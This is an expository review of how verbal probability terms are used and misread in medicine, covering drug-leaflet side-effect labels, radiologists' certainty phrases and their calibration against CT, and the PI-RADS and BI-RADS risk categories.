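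The clearest sign of improvement comes from *The effect of positively framing side-effect risk in two different formats* (Webster and Rubin, 2020). In this study, 1,067 people in England read a leaflet for an invented antibiotic, and 356 of them saw the side effects listed in the current European style, which gives both the word and the number. When asked how many of 10,000 people taking the drug would feel sick, 77% of that group gave a number inside the official band for "common". In the 2017 survey of English adults, which gave only the word, 81% put a "common" mild effect above that band. The samples differ, but such a large gap is hard to explain without the printed number.

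The participants in the antibiotic study were also unusually careful readers. The survey software removed 1,208 of the 2,865 people assigned a leaflet because they left it within a minute, and another 590 because they failed a check on its contents. Patients who only glance at a leaflet at home may well do worse.

Yang and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence that verbal descriptors inflate perceived risk as moderate. Most of that evidence comes from tests of words without numbers. The narrower claim that a word does harm even with a number beside it rests mainly on the paclitaxel trial.

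### What a band leaves out

The number in the template is an upper limit, not an estimate. Constipation affected 2.5% of patients in the statin trials, or 1 in 40, but the template's wording for that frequency is "up to 1 in 10". A patient who takes 1 in 10 as the actual rate overestimates the risk fourfold, though she has read the leaflet correctly. For a side effect that affects exactly 1 in 100 people, she would overestimate the risk tenfold.

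At the top of the scale, the error is in the opposite direction. "More than 1 in 10" covers both a side effect that 11% of patients get and one that 90% get. A reader who focuses on the "1 in 10" will slightly underestimate the first risk and greatly underestimate the second.

This seems to have happened with the antibiotic leaflet, which listed diarrhoea as very common. Only 15% of people who read the current format gave an answer that Webster and Rubin counted as correct, and nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers were too low. They suggest that "more than" is too vague, so people rely on the concrete figure. The failure is less severe than it looks, since the accepted range was 1,001 to 2,000 people in 10,000 and an answer of exactly 1,000 missed it by one. But readers could not have told from the leaflet whether the true figure was 1,100 or 9,000.

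For the other four side effects in the study, between 77% and 80% of readers answered correctly. The scoring favours this format, because anyone who copied the upper limit, turning "up to 1 in 10" into 1,000 in 10,000, was always within the correct range. The result shows that most careful readers can convert the number, but not whether they understood that the true rate might be a tenth of it.

The same band can also be described with quite different numbers. The registry entry for the paclitaxel trial illustrates British advice with the phrase "common (it may affect more than 1 in 100 people)", which gives the lower limit of the band. Both this phrase and "up to 1 in 10", which gives the upper limit, are true of every common side effect, but a reader who remembers only the figure will remember a risk ten times higher from the second.

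In *Perceived risk of tamoxifen side effects*, Knapp, Gardner and colleagues (2010) gave 134 website users either exact frequencies or frequency bands, with or without verbal labels. People given exact frequencies were more accurate than those given bands on two of the four side effects and on the chance of having any side effect. For pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, people who saw a verbal label with the number gave more accurate estimates than people who saw only the number. Knapp and colleagues conclude that words may help with infrequent side effects, perhaps because a very small number means little to many readers unless it is also described as small.

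They also concede that a long list of exact figures would be hard to digest. For side effects rarer than "common", estimates often depend on spontaneous reports, so printing "3 in 10,000" would suggest more precision than the data have. Exact figures make the most sense for frequent side effects, where trials give good counts and "more than 1 in 10" leaves out the most information.

The template leaves out the chance of getting at least one side effect. Diarrhoea alone was supposed to affect more than 1,000 in 10,000 people who took the invented antibiotic, so the total number with any side effect had to be above 1,000. Only 22% of the people who read the current format gave an answer that high. Webster and Rubin suggest that this total may be what patients most need to know.

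### Percentages or counts

The template uses counts of people rather than percentages. Knapp defended that choice in Cancer Research UK's *Confusing leaflets put patients off medication* (2009). He called percentages "abstract concepts that some people will not understand" and recommended "three in 10 people" over "30 per cent". The evidence at the time was modest. *Perceived risk of medicine side effects* had found only a partial advantage for natural frequencies over percentages in its Taxol and ibuprofen experiments.

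A later trial, reported in *Evaluating a combined (frequency and percentage) risk expression* (2011), gave 129 people, most of whom had cancer, information about tamoxifen in one of three formats: "affects 25% of people", "affects 1 in 4 people", or both together. Their risk estimates did not differ between formats, but just over half said they preferred to have both.

The choice between counts and percentages may matter more for rare events. Two of the three antibiotic leaflets stated risks as the share of people who would *not* get a side effect, one in counts and the other in percentages. For diarrhoea and nausea, readers did about equally well with either format. For anaemia, 77% of readers were right with "999 in 1000 people are not affected" but only 54% with "99.9%", and for seizures the figures were 86% and 54%. Decimals probably caused much of the difficulty, but the question also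 asked for a number out of 10,000, which somewhat favoured people who had just read a count.

### The case for keeping the word

Someone told that a drug has a 9% risk of dizziness may not know whether that is high for a drug. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who design decision aids for patients, argues that readers tend not to use unfamiliar numbers unless something helps them understand what the numbers mean. It cites studies of hospital quality ratings in which labels such as "poor" and "excellent" led people to use the figures more. When the labels were there, less numerate people also relied less on their mood, which had nothing to do with the quality of the hospitals.

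*Presenting Numeric Information with Percentages and Descriptive Risk Labels* (Sinayev, Peters and colleagues, 2015) reports an American experiment in which 368 members of an internet panel read about the side effects of an imaginary cholesterol drug. Each person saw the risks as percentages or as frequencies, with or without a verbal risk label. Those who saw percentages with labels identified the right likelihood from a table 95% of the time, against an average of 81% for the other three formats. They were also slightly more willing to take the drug (3.3 against 2.95 on a scale from 0 to 6). When labels were present, willingness depended less on a person's age and skill with numbers.

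This result could easily be compatible with the British trials, despite seeming to contradict them, because the studies measured different things. The American task was to find a likelihood in a table, and a label might help people pick out the right row. The British participants had to say how likely they thought a side effect was, and the everyday meaning of "common" can raise their estimates.

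The numbers also differed, with a percentage beside the label in the American experiment and a wide range in the paclitaxel trial. A range leaves readers to choose a value within it, which gives a misleading word more room to influence them. If this is right, the word should do less harm next to an exact figure than next to "up to 1 in 10", though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

The American result also supports the European template less than it first appears to, because the template pairs words with frequencies, and the frequency format with labels was one of the three formats that averaged 81%. Sinayev and colleagues add that their panel was older, better educated and better off than the average American, which is a drawback in a study of who needs help with numbers.

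Yang and colleagues recommend that words should not dominate the number next to them, either in layout or in meaning. Their review omits this experiment, the best evidence in favour of labels, because they included only studies tied to a named regulatory programme. Büchter and colleagues also recommend numbers, but think the combined format may be the best compromise for a mixed audience, since some patients want figures and others find them confusing. They cite a British study in which a third of adults over 50 had limited health literacy.

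Ellen Peters, one of the American researchers, has joined two colleagues in advising doctors to give patients numbers, not just labels. Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (2025) condensed the advice into "Stop saying 'rare.' Say '2 in 100.'" The European scale classes 2 in 100 as common, so an American magazine for doctors and a European leaflet would put opposite labels on the same risk. A patient could see that they meant the same risk only if both gave the number.

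### Wording and symptoms

Most of these studies measure only what people believe. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2018), in *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting*, tested whether a leaflet's wording affects the symptoms people report. They gave 203 healthy volunteers at a London hospital a placebo and told them it was a well-known tablet available without prescription. Half of the volunteers read a leaflet in the standard style ("Common, 1 in 10 people will be affected"), and the other half read a positively framed one ("Uncommon, 90% of people will not be affected"). An hour later, they reported any symptoms.

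In the group with the standard leaflet, 54.5% blamed the tablet for at least one symptom, compared with 39.2% in the other group. The tablet contained no drug, so all of these symptoms must have been due to expectation or coincidence, and the only planned difference between the groups was the leaflet. However, the number and severity of the symptoms that people attributed to the tablet were not significantly lower in the other group.

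The trial also can't show which change in the leaflet mattered. The new version gave the share of people who stay well instead of the share who don't, but it also replaced a count with a percentage and "Common" with "Uncommon". Because "common" affects estimates so strongly, the new word could account for a good part of the result. Webster and Rubin kept the same kind of word change in their antibiotic study because "common" next to "9 in 10 people are not affected" read like a contradiction, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of giving the share who stay well.

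That study shows that people's expectations can differ greatly from the figures they read. Of the people who read that diarrhoea was "very common" and affected more than 1 in 10, 35% thought they were likely or very likely to get it. Others read a reworded leaflet, which said that it was "uncommon" and that 8 in 10 people were not affected, a risk of 20%. Only 8% of them expected to get it, although 63% correctly estimated how many people would. The rewording made people better informed about diarrhoea and less worried.

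Other trials of positive framing have had less consistent results. In *The Influence of Side Effect Information Framing on Nocebo Effects*, Faasse, Huynh and colleagues (2019) studied 112 people, some of whom took a sham capsule that they believed was a sedative. Positive framing reduced the listed side effects during the session, but the difference was gone by the next day. Evidence from real medicines is sparse. *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments*, a review of brief psychological interventions, describes a trial in which people reported fewer side effects from a flu vaccine when the information emphasised those who have none. In another trial, telling patients that side effects were a sign the drug was working made no significant difference. Among the 27 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the London placebo trial was the only randomised one to measure anything beyond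 stated beliefs, and none showed that better wording led to fewer medication errors or less harm from drugs.

A leaflet that calms people by making them underestimate a risk would undermine informed consent. So far this doesn't seem to happen. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* found only one study that had checked. People in that study overestimated the risk under both kinds of framing, but by less when the framing was positive. In the antibiotic study, people's estimates were about as accurate overall with the positively framed counts as with the current format.

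The relabelling is harder to defend because it means calling a 20% risk "uncommon", when that is more than twenty times the top of the word's official band. A patient with two medicines, one with an old leaflet and one with a new one, could find that "uncommon" means 1 in 5 in one leaflet and 1 in 500 in the other.

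## Certainty phrases in radiology reports

A radiologist's "likely pneumonia" refers to one patient, unlike "common" in a leaflet. A later scan, biopsy or operation can sometimes show whether that patient has the disease, so researchers can compare the radiologist's wording with the result.

A certainty phrase can fail in two ways. The doctor who ordered the scan may read "likely" as 60% when the radiologist meant 90%. Or both doctors may take it to mean 75%, but only half of the patients for whom the radiologist writes "likely" turn out to have the disease. A shared definition can prevent the misunderstanding, but the radiologist's estimates may still be wrong.

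The certainty phrase in a radiology report can change a patient's treatment. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* gives the example of a doctor who orders a follow-up CT scan for "possible" pneumonia but might start antibiotics immediately if the report uses "likely".

### The list at Memorial Sloan Kettering

In 2009, Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, adopted a short list of certainty phrases and gave each one a probability.

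| Phrase | Probability that the finding is present |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | over 90% |
| Suspicious for, probable | about 75% |
| Possible | about 50% |
| Less likely | about 25% |
| Unlikely | under 10% |

*How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak, 2016) reports that the hospital includes the list in every radiology report, so readers get the definition together with the word. Patients with a European leaflet did not get a definition until companies began to print numbers.

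The list's values are also much closer to ordinary usage than the European ones. O'Brien's GPs and lay readers gave "probable" almost exactly the same value as the list. The fit is worse for "possible", which the GPs put at 25%, the list's value for "less likely". Lay readers put "unlikely" at about twice the list's value, whereas lay estimates for "rare" side effects were at least a hundred times too high.

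Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues, in *Value of a standardized lexicon for reporting levels of diagnostic certainty*, compared one hospital's routine prostate MRI reports from 2007 with those from 2011. The radiologists had tried to judge from the scans whether the tumour had grown through the prostate's outer layer. All the patients had prostate cancer and later had the prostate removed, so pathologists could check this by examining the whole organ.

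In the 254 earlier reports, radiologists used 38 different terms for how certain they were that the tumour had spread in this way. They used the five-point list in 85.3% of the 211 later reports. In the rest, they only described where the tumour lay in relation to the outer layer, according to a conference poster on the same project by Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014).

The phrases also separated the men whose tumours had spread from the others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.852. But AUROC measures only this separation, so it doesn't show that "consistent with" was right more than 90% of the time.

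Wibmer and colleagues note that accuracy was similar to what others had reported for MRI, so they don't suggest that the list made radiologists better at reading scans. They hope the list prevents miscommunication, but the study measured only what radiologists wrote and didn't test how surgeons understood it.

Horvat, Moraes and colleagues (2026) adapted the list for Brazil in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, using a panel of 27 people, nearly all doctors. They replaced "suspicious for" and "probable" with "suggestive of", dropped "unlikely", and redefined "less likely" as any probability under 25%. As a result, a finding with a 5% probability is called "less likely" in São Paulo but "unlikely" in New York.

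Before agreeing on the wording, the panel members compared two reports on the same patient, one in free text and one with a fixed structure and standard phrases. Sixteen of the 18 radiologists and eight of the nine other members thought the structured report was better for guiding decisions. But that report was also shorter and arranged by organ, and nobody asked the panel members what probabilities they inferred from either report.

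The structured report was inconsistent about a new lesion beside the liver, calling it "suspicious for metastasis" in the findings and "consistent with metastasis" in the conclusion. On the Memorial Sloan Kettering list, the first phrase means a probability of cancer of about 75% and the second means over 90%. Thirteen of the 18 radiologists rated the report "very precise".

### Which phrases doctors read alike

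*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* draws on a 2003 survey in which radiologists and other doctors ranked 15 phrases by how much certainty each expressed. The two groups agreed well on "diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely", but not on "likely" or "consistent with".

The researchers then searched 5,598 abdominal imaging reports that one academic hospital produced over three months in 2016. Of these, 2,071 (37%) contained at least one certainty phrase in their conclusions, but only 119 of those (6%) contained a phrase with good agreement. That share ranged from 0 to 14% among radiologists. "Likely" was the most common phrase.

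The researchers recommend education and clear standards, but radiologists still need other phrases for most of their uncertain cases, because doctors agree best about the phrases that express the least doubt. Two of the three phrases with good agreement express near certainty, and the other is for findings that are probably absent. A radiologist who thinks the chance of a tumour is 60% can't honestly use any of them.

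A later survey, *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), also covered the middle of the scale. Atul Shinagare and colleagues asked 239 radiologists at one academic hospital which phrase they preferred for each of six levels of certainty, and 142 replied.

| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Radiologists who chose it |
|---|---|---|
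| 100% confident | Consistent with | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | Highly suggestive of | 46.5% |
| High likelihood | Most likely | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | May represent | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | Unlikely | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | Very unlikely | 40.1% |

"May represent" was the only phrase to get a majority, and the majority was narrow. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.217. These radiologists all worked at the same institution, so a doctor there who receives reports from several of them would need to know how each one uses these phrases.

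Radiologists and the doctors who read their reports can also differ systematically in how they interpret these phrases. In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016) gave both groups ten phrases about metastatic disease (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) and asked how likely the patient was to have it. The groups broadly agreed on which phrases were strong and which were weak, but radiologists gave higher probabilities for five of them, including "suspicious for", "compatible with" and "diagnostic for". The mismatch was the opposite for the drug leaflets, whose readers inferred much higher risks than the writers meant.

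Both groups in this survey tended to choose the lowest available answer for "may represent metastatic disease", whereas Shinagare's radiologists preferred "may represent" for an intermediate likelihood. Naming the disease might explain the difference, since readers adjust for base rates and Shinagare's question named no disease. The answer options also differed, so the two surveys may not conflict.

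"Consistent with" is the most problematic phrase. Literally, it means only that the image doesn't rule the diagnosis out, but Memorial Sloan Kettering uses it for over 90% certainty, and the radiologists in Shinagare's study preferred it for expressing complete confidence. It also produced the statistically clearest difference between radiologists and primary care doctors in the survey by Gunn and colleagues.

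Researchers who work with AI-written reports also treat "consistent with" in different ways. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of how to evaluate chest X-ray reports, gives "consistent with atelectasis" (collapse of part of a lung) and "likely represents atelectasis" as examples of essentially the same level of uncertainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of texts they rewrite, counts "most consistent with" as a marker of doubt. An evaluation that treats "consistent with" and "likely" as synonyms would miss an AI system swapping them, though the swap would matter at Memorial Sloan Kettering.

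Radiologists may not use a certainty scale even when their hospital provides one. *Adoption of a diagnostic certainty scale in abdominal imaging* describes an academic health system where radiologists could insert a scale at the end of a report. Certainty phrases appeared in 65.3% of 124,501 reports over two years. One month after the launch, only 82 of the 2,310 reports with such phrases (3.6%) included the scale. Memorial Sloan Kettering avoided this problem by putting its list in every report.

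### Comparing X-ray reports with CT scans

In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested whether words like "likely" are right for the patients whose reports contain them, which surveys can't show. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The two scans in each pair were taken no more than 12 hours apart, so they should show the same state of the lungs. CT gives a more detailed, three-dimensional picture, so they treated the CT report as the correct answer.

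A language model extracted each finding and its certainty phrase from the reports. It was right for 97% of the X-ray labels and 91% of the CT labels in about 150 reports that the researchers had labelled by hand. CT reports contain hedges too, so a CT report that says "likely oedema" (fluid in the lungs) counts as only partial confirmation.

Wang and colleagues represent each phrase as a curve over probabilities from 0 to 100%, whereas the usual test of calibration would give it one number, such as 75% for "likely". The curves are beta distributions, whose shape depends on two parameters. The curve for "may represent" is a broad hump centred on about 50%, and most of the area under the curve for "consistent with" lies between 90 and 100%. The spread of each curve covers both the range that one person has in mind and the differences between people.

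The curves come from a survey of 142 radiologists, apparently the one by Shinagare and colleagues. Some respondents used "possibly" for probabilities below 5%, and one used it for 75 to 90%. If this is the same survey, radiologists were asked which phrase they would choose for a given probability, so the curves describe how they say they write. Referring doctors might well interpret the phrases differently.

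To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 100% into 100 narrow bins. With single numbers, each report would fall into one bin. With curves, it is divided among the bins in proportion to how much of its phrase's curve lies in each. The confirmation rate in bin $m$ is then

$$\text{rate}_m = \frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}}$$

where $w_{nm}$ is the share of report $n$ that falls in the bin, and $y_n$ is 1 if CT confirmed the finding and 0 if it didn't. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE), with the confirmation rate in place of accuracy.

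Here is a small example with invented counts and only three bins. Suppose a radiologist writes "possibly oedema" in 100 reports and "likely oedema" in another 100, and CT confirms 40 of the "possibly" findings and 50 of the "likely" ones. The middle columns of the table show how each phrase's meaning is spread over the scale.

| Bin (stated probability) | Share of "possibly" | Share of "likely" | Reports in the bin | Confirmed by CT |
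|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (20%) | 50% | 0% | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Middle (50%) | 40% | 30% | 70 | 31 (44%) |
| High (80%) | 10% | 70% | 80 | 39 (49%) |

The radiologist is underconfident in the low bin, where oedema is present twice as often as she states. In the high bin, she is overconfident by 31 percentage points. The ECE, which is the weighted average of the gaps, is 0.195.

### How the method suggests another phrase

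To find better wording, Wang and colleagues calculate how much each possible swap of phrases would reduce the ECE per use. Suppose a third phrase, "may represent", has 20% of its spread in the low bin, 60% in the middle bin and 20% in the high bin. If the radiologist had written it in place of every "likely", the ECE in the example would fall from 0.195 to 0.15. Half of the reports used "likely", so dividing the reduction of 0.045 by one half gives an improvement of 0.09 per use.

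They then look for the set of swaps that reduces the error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. This is an optimal transport problem, a type of calculation first developed to find the cheapest way to move goods from one set of places to another. The solution can change only some uses of a phrase, for example replacing "likely" with "maybe" in 30% of cases.

The limit on changing the mix of phrases is needed because better calibration can come with a loss of discrimination. If about half of the findings were real, a radiologist could become well calibrated by writing "maybe" about everything, but her reports would no longer distinguish real findings from absent ones. Wang and colleagues warn against suggestions that turn every "present" into "maybe". How much their method can improve calibration also depends on how well the radiologist already discriminates.

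For oedema, the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, it recommended replacing "absent" with "may", because CT showed collapsed lung tissue in many patients whose X-ray reports had said there was none. (A figure caption has "present" instead of "absent", probably by mistake, since that swap would worsen underconfidence.) Changes like these reduced the error on reports held back for testing. But a computer made the swaps, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it while dictating.

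### Too cautious with "possibly", too sure with "likely"

Overall, the radiologists were underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about common conditions like atelectasis and overconfident about more ambiguous ones like infection. Wang and colleagues note that the overall pattern fits earlier research on how people perceive probabilities.

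Part of this pattern may come from the method. In the invented example, the average of the spread is 38% for "possibly" and 71% for "likely". Suppose CT had confirmed 38 of the "possibly" findings and 71 of the "likely" ones. The radiologist would be perfectly calibrated under a method that gave each phrase a single number. With the spreads, the confirmation rate would be 38% in the low bin instead of the expected 20%, and 67% in the high bin instead of 80%. The ECE would be 0.105, and she would seem underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the high bin.

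This happens because the calculation applies the same confirmation rate to every part of a phrase's curve. A radiologist who writes "possibly" when she means 20% may well be right less often than one who means 60%, but the data don't identify which of them wrote a given report. The effect is stronger when the curves are wider. The published pattern could still be mostly real, but its overall shape is weaker evidence than it looks.

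The differences between diseases are harder to explain in this way, since the same curves apply to all of them. Using CT as the reference may explain some of the underconfidence about atelectasis, because CT can show small areas of collapse that are invisible on the X-ray. The patients are also not typical, because their doctors wanted both an X-ray and a CT within half a day. "Possibly pneumonia" may be right less often in the many patients whose doctors saw no need for a CT.

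The radiologists, who are given invented names, also differed from one another. "Bo" often wrote "may", while "Christen" preferred "likely". "Avinash" had a calibration curve much like Bo's but a larger overall error, presumably because he more often used the phrases that were most miscalibrated. A hospital-wide correction would therefore suit some radiologists better than others.

The radiologists wrote these reports between January and September 2023. An online course on standard certainty phrases, Shinagare's *Diagnostic Certainty Scale* (2022), had been available since August 2022 to radiologists in the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's. It is unclear how many of them had taken it, but such a course mainly helps radiologists choose the same word for the same probability. It gives them no feedback on how often the diagnoses they call "likely" turn out to be right.

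Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to language models, which can also choose from a fixed list of certainty phrases.

### The rest of the sentence

Both the Memorial Sloan Kettering list and Wang's curves are based on the assumption that a phrase means the same thing wherever it appears. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty, so they rate whole sentences.

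Among the 42 most common hedging phrases in 1,473 chest X-ray reports, "or" was the most frequent, with 373 uses, against 239 for "likely" and 215 for "may". No certainty list includes "or", but a radiologist who writes "atelectasis or pneumonia" is clearly unsure about both. The word doesn't show which is more probable, or whether she is considering a third explanation.

To rank the phrases, Rabaey and colleagues showed four language models pairs of real sentences and asked which sentence expressed more certainty that the finding was present. Each model made 8,610 comparisons. The researchers turned the results into a ranking with a rating system from competitive gaming, which ranks players by their wins and losses. They then placed each of 2,066 uncertain statements from the reports in this ranking by comparing it with sentences whose phrases already had a rank.

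Six doctors checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with it 78% of the time on average. They agreed well with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement was much lower in Shinagare's survey (0.217), but the two statistics measure different things, and picking the stronger of two phrases is an easier task than the survey's. Doctors seem to agree on which phrase is stronger but not on what probability each phrase stands for. Vogel and colleagues found the same for probability words in general when they pooled studies.

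The last step, converting ranks to probabilities, is the weakest. Two radiologists rated example sentences for the lowest phrase, "less likely", and the highest, "most likely". Their ratings averaged 17% and 84%, and a formula set the probabilities for the phrases in between. The 17% is lower than the 25% used for "less likely" at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that a larger group of experts would capture the disagreement better.

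The models also compared sentences in which a placeholder had replaced the name of the finding. This kept the comparison neutral, but it removed the information a reader would use to judge how common or serious the condition is. The final probabilities therefore reflect "given patient history" but not any difference between a "possible" fracture and a "possible" cancer. No one checked the probabilities against later scans, so they describe the certainty a sentence conveys, which may differ from how often the sentence is right.

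### Hedging and agreement between radiologists

If radiologists hedge when a case is hard, their hedged readings should be the ones other radiologists would dispute. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries as they talked through chest X-rays, which produced 103,592 spoken readings of 50,312 images.

The readers generally hedged more when a reading was harder. They hedged in 44.2% of readings when the image quality was good and in 84.1% when it was not. They hedged in 78.1% of readings that mentioned pneumonia, on which they often disagreed (kappa 0.30). They hedged in 47.7% of readings that mentioned a collapsed lung caused by trapped air (pneumothorax), on which they almost always agreed (kappa 0.92).

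Hedging was a much poorer guide for individual readings. Sharma and colleagues compared each reading with the radiologist's original report on the image. Confidence and agreement matched in 54.3% of readings, meaning the reader either was confident and agreed with the report or hedged and disagreed. The reader was confident but disagreed in 23.0% of readings, and hedged but agreed in 22.7%.

Confidence and agreement matched in 54.3% of readings, only slightly more than the 52% or so expected if hedging had been unrelated to agreement. Readers hedged in about 61% of all readings. These totals imply that confident readings agreed with the original report about 42% of the time and hedged ones about 37% of the time. Experience made little difference, with matches in 53.6% of readings by the most junior trainees and 54.1% of those by fully trained radiologists.

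The test was crude, however, because one "may" or "likely" anywhere in a reading counted as a hedge, even if it concerned a minor finding and the reader was sure about everything else. The original report was also a single radiologist's opinion, which Sharma and colleagues accept may be wrong, so a reader who confidently disagreed with it might have been right. Participants were also told to think aloud and say as much as possible, and they would probably hedge less in a report for a colleague. Wang and colleagues' comparison with CT is the better test of whether certainty phrases match the facts, but CheXthought gives good reason to doubt that the mere presence of a hedge is very informative about a case.

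### When the two failures meet

Radiologists' overconfidence and readers' misunderstanding can partly cancel out. Radiologists in the Boston study were too sure when they used strong phrases, and the primary care doctors surveyed by Gunn and colleagues took several strong phrases to mean less than radiologists did. If both patterns held among the same doctors, the readers' lower estimates might be closer to the truth than the radiologists' own. A hospital that taught its doctors to read "consistent with" as over 90%, without checking how often the diagnosis was right, could then make their decisions worse. This is only a possibility, because the studies covered different diseases and doctors, but it's a reason to check outcomes before setting a definition.

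Prostate MRI reports can use words whose ordinary meaning is clear but doesn't match the actual risk. The reports use a standard score, PI-RADS, which comes with set words for how likely a significant cancer is. Dallmer, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perceptions of Standardized Risk Language*, asked 1,204 men how much risk these words conveyed and compared their answers with the risks in American urology guidelines.

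| Score and word | Risk in the guidelines | Men's median estimate from the word alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3, "equivocal" | 11% | 50% |
| 4, "likely" | 37% | 75% |
| 5, "highly likely" | 70% | 87% |

The men's 75% is close to what O'Brien's GPs took "likely" to mean and to what Memorial Sloan Kettering means by "probable", so the men didn't misunderstand the word. Most doctors would presumably read it the same way if they didn't know the score's definition. The problem is the scoring system, which uses "likely" for scans on which nearly two in three men don't have a significant cancer.

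Stating the risk as a number barely helped the men. Their median estimate for a "likely" lesion was 72% when they read a full report without the number and 70% when the report included it. The share who got the risk right rose from 3% to 11%, mostly among men who were good with numbers. The current European leaflets convey risk much better, at least to careful readers, perhaps because they print the number right beside the word, while a radiology report puts it among technical details.

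## Breast imaging categories that tie words to actions

Breast radiologists have a scoring system similar to the prostate one, but with a recommended action for each category. The American College of Radiology first published the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) in 1993 and released the current version, v2025, in November 2025. The table is based on the college's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

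| Category and label | Stated chance of cancer | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Incomplete | none given | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1, Negative | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2, Benign | essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3, Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4, Suspicious | above 2%, under 95% | Biopsy |
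| 4A, Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B, Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C, High suspicion | above 50%, under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5, Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6, Known biopsy-proven malignancy | none given | Treatment, usually surgery |

*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* points out that only a few cancers have a system like this. Radiologists therefore still choose their own certainty phrases for most findings.

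### What the reader has to work out

The labels convey probability poorly. "Suspicious" covers a lesion with a 3% chance of being cancer and one with a 94% chance. "Probably benign" is supposed to mean at least a 98% chance that the lesion is benign, but lay readers take "probable" to mean about 70% on average, which would leave a 30% chance of cancer.

That kind of gap misleads people reading a drug leaflet because they may have only the word to go on. A family doctor who reads "suspicious" in a mammogram report might take it to mean a 20% or an 80% chance of cancer, but she arranges a biopsy either way. US rules require every mammography report to include the category's label but make the category number optional, according to the American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* (2024).

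The patient still has to interpret the label, since she decides whether to accept the advice and how much to worry. Nobody seems to have directly tested how likely patients think cancer is when they read these labels, but some indirect evidence suggests that "probably benign" doesn't reassure everyone. *Outcome of imaging and biopsy of BI-RADS category 3 lesions* followed 2,319 such lesions, for which the standard advice is to wait. Doctors biopsied 173 of them (7.5%), mostly because the patient or her physician wanted it. The biopsy rate was 15.2% in women under 40 and 4.8% in older women, although cancer is rarer in the younger group.

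*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings. After a normal result, 77% of women came back for their next screening, compared with 67% after a false alarm that led to a recommendation for biopsy and 61% after one that led to short-interval follow-up. Months of waiting may unsettle women more than a biopsy that gives a clear answer, though some may have tired of extra appointments.

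### How often each category turns out to be cancer

Each category has a stated range of cancer probability, so a clinic can test its radiologists' calibration by counting how many lesions in each category were cancer. Radiologists who write "likely" in free text rarely get this test.

Elezaby, Li and colleagues (2018) did this in *ACR BI-RADS Assessment Category 4 Subdivisions in Diagnostic Mammography*, using a US national database of 1.3 million diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or an abnormal screening result. The table compares the cancer rates they found with those from three smaller studies: *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion*, from a Thai hospital; *Correlation Between BI-RADS 4 Subcategories and Histopathological Outcomes in Mexican Women*, with 173 patients in Mexico City; and *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*,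 which covered 419 lesions seen on MRI.

| Category | Stated range | US database | Thai hospital | Mexico City | MRI study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | above 2%, up to 10% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 14.2% |
| 4B | above 10%, up to 50% | 22% | 29.8% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| 4C | above 50%, under 95% | 69.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 77.2% |

Eleven of the twelve rates fall inside the stated range. The European words for side effects do far worse with readers, as did the Boston radiologists' certainty phrases with CT. But the ranges are wide enough that a "moderate suspicion" lesion was nearly twice as likely to be cancer in Mexico City as in the United States, and both rates count as correct.

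The only cancer rate outside its category's range is for 4A on MRI. The current version of BI-RADS extends the 4A to 4C subdivisions to MRI. In *BI-RADS v2025*, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) describe the published cancer rates as consistent with the thresholds. But the 4A rates they list go up to 14.2%, and the study that reported 14.2% concluded that 4A on MRI did not match the benchmark.

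American radiologists also used the subdivisions for only a third of their category 4 mammograms. They labeled the rest only "suspicious", so a woman whose lesion would have been 4A got the same label as one whose lesion would have been 4C, though the second was about nine times as likely to have cancer. Across all category 4 cases with a known result, 21.1% were cancer.

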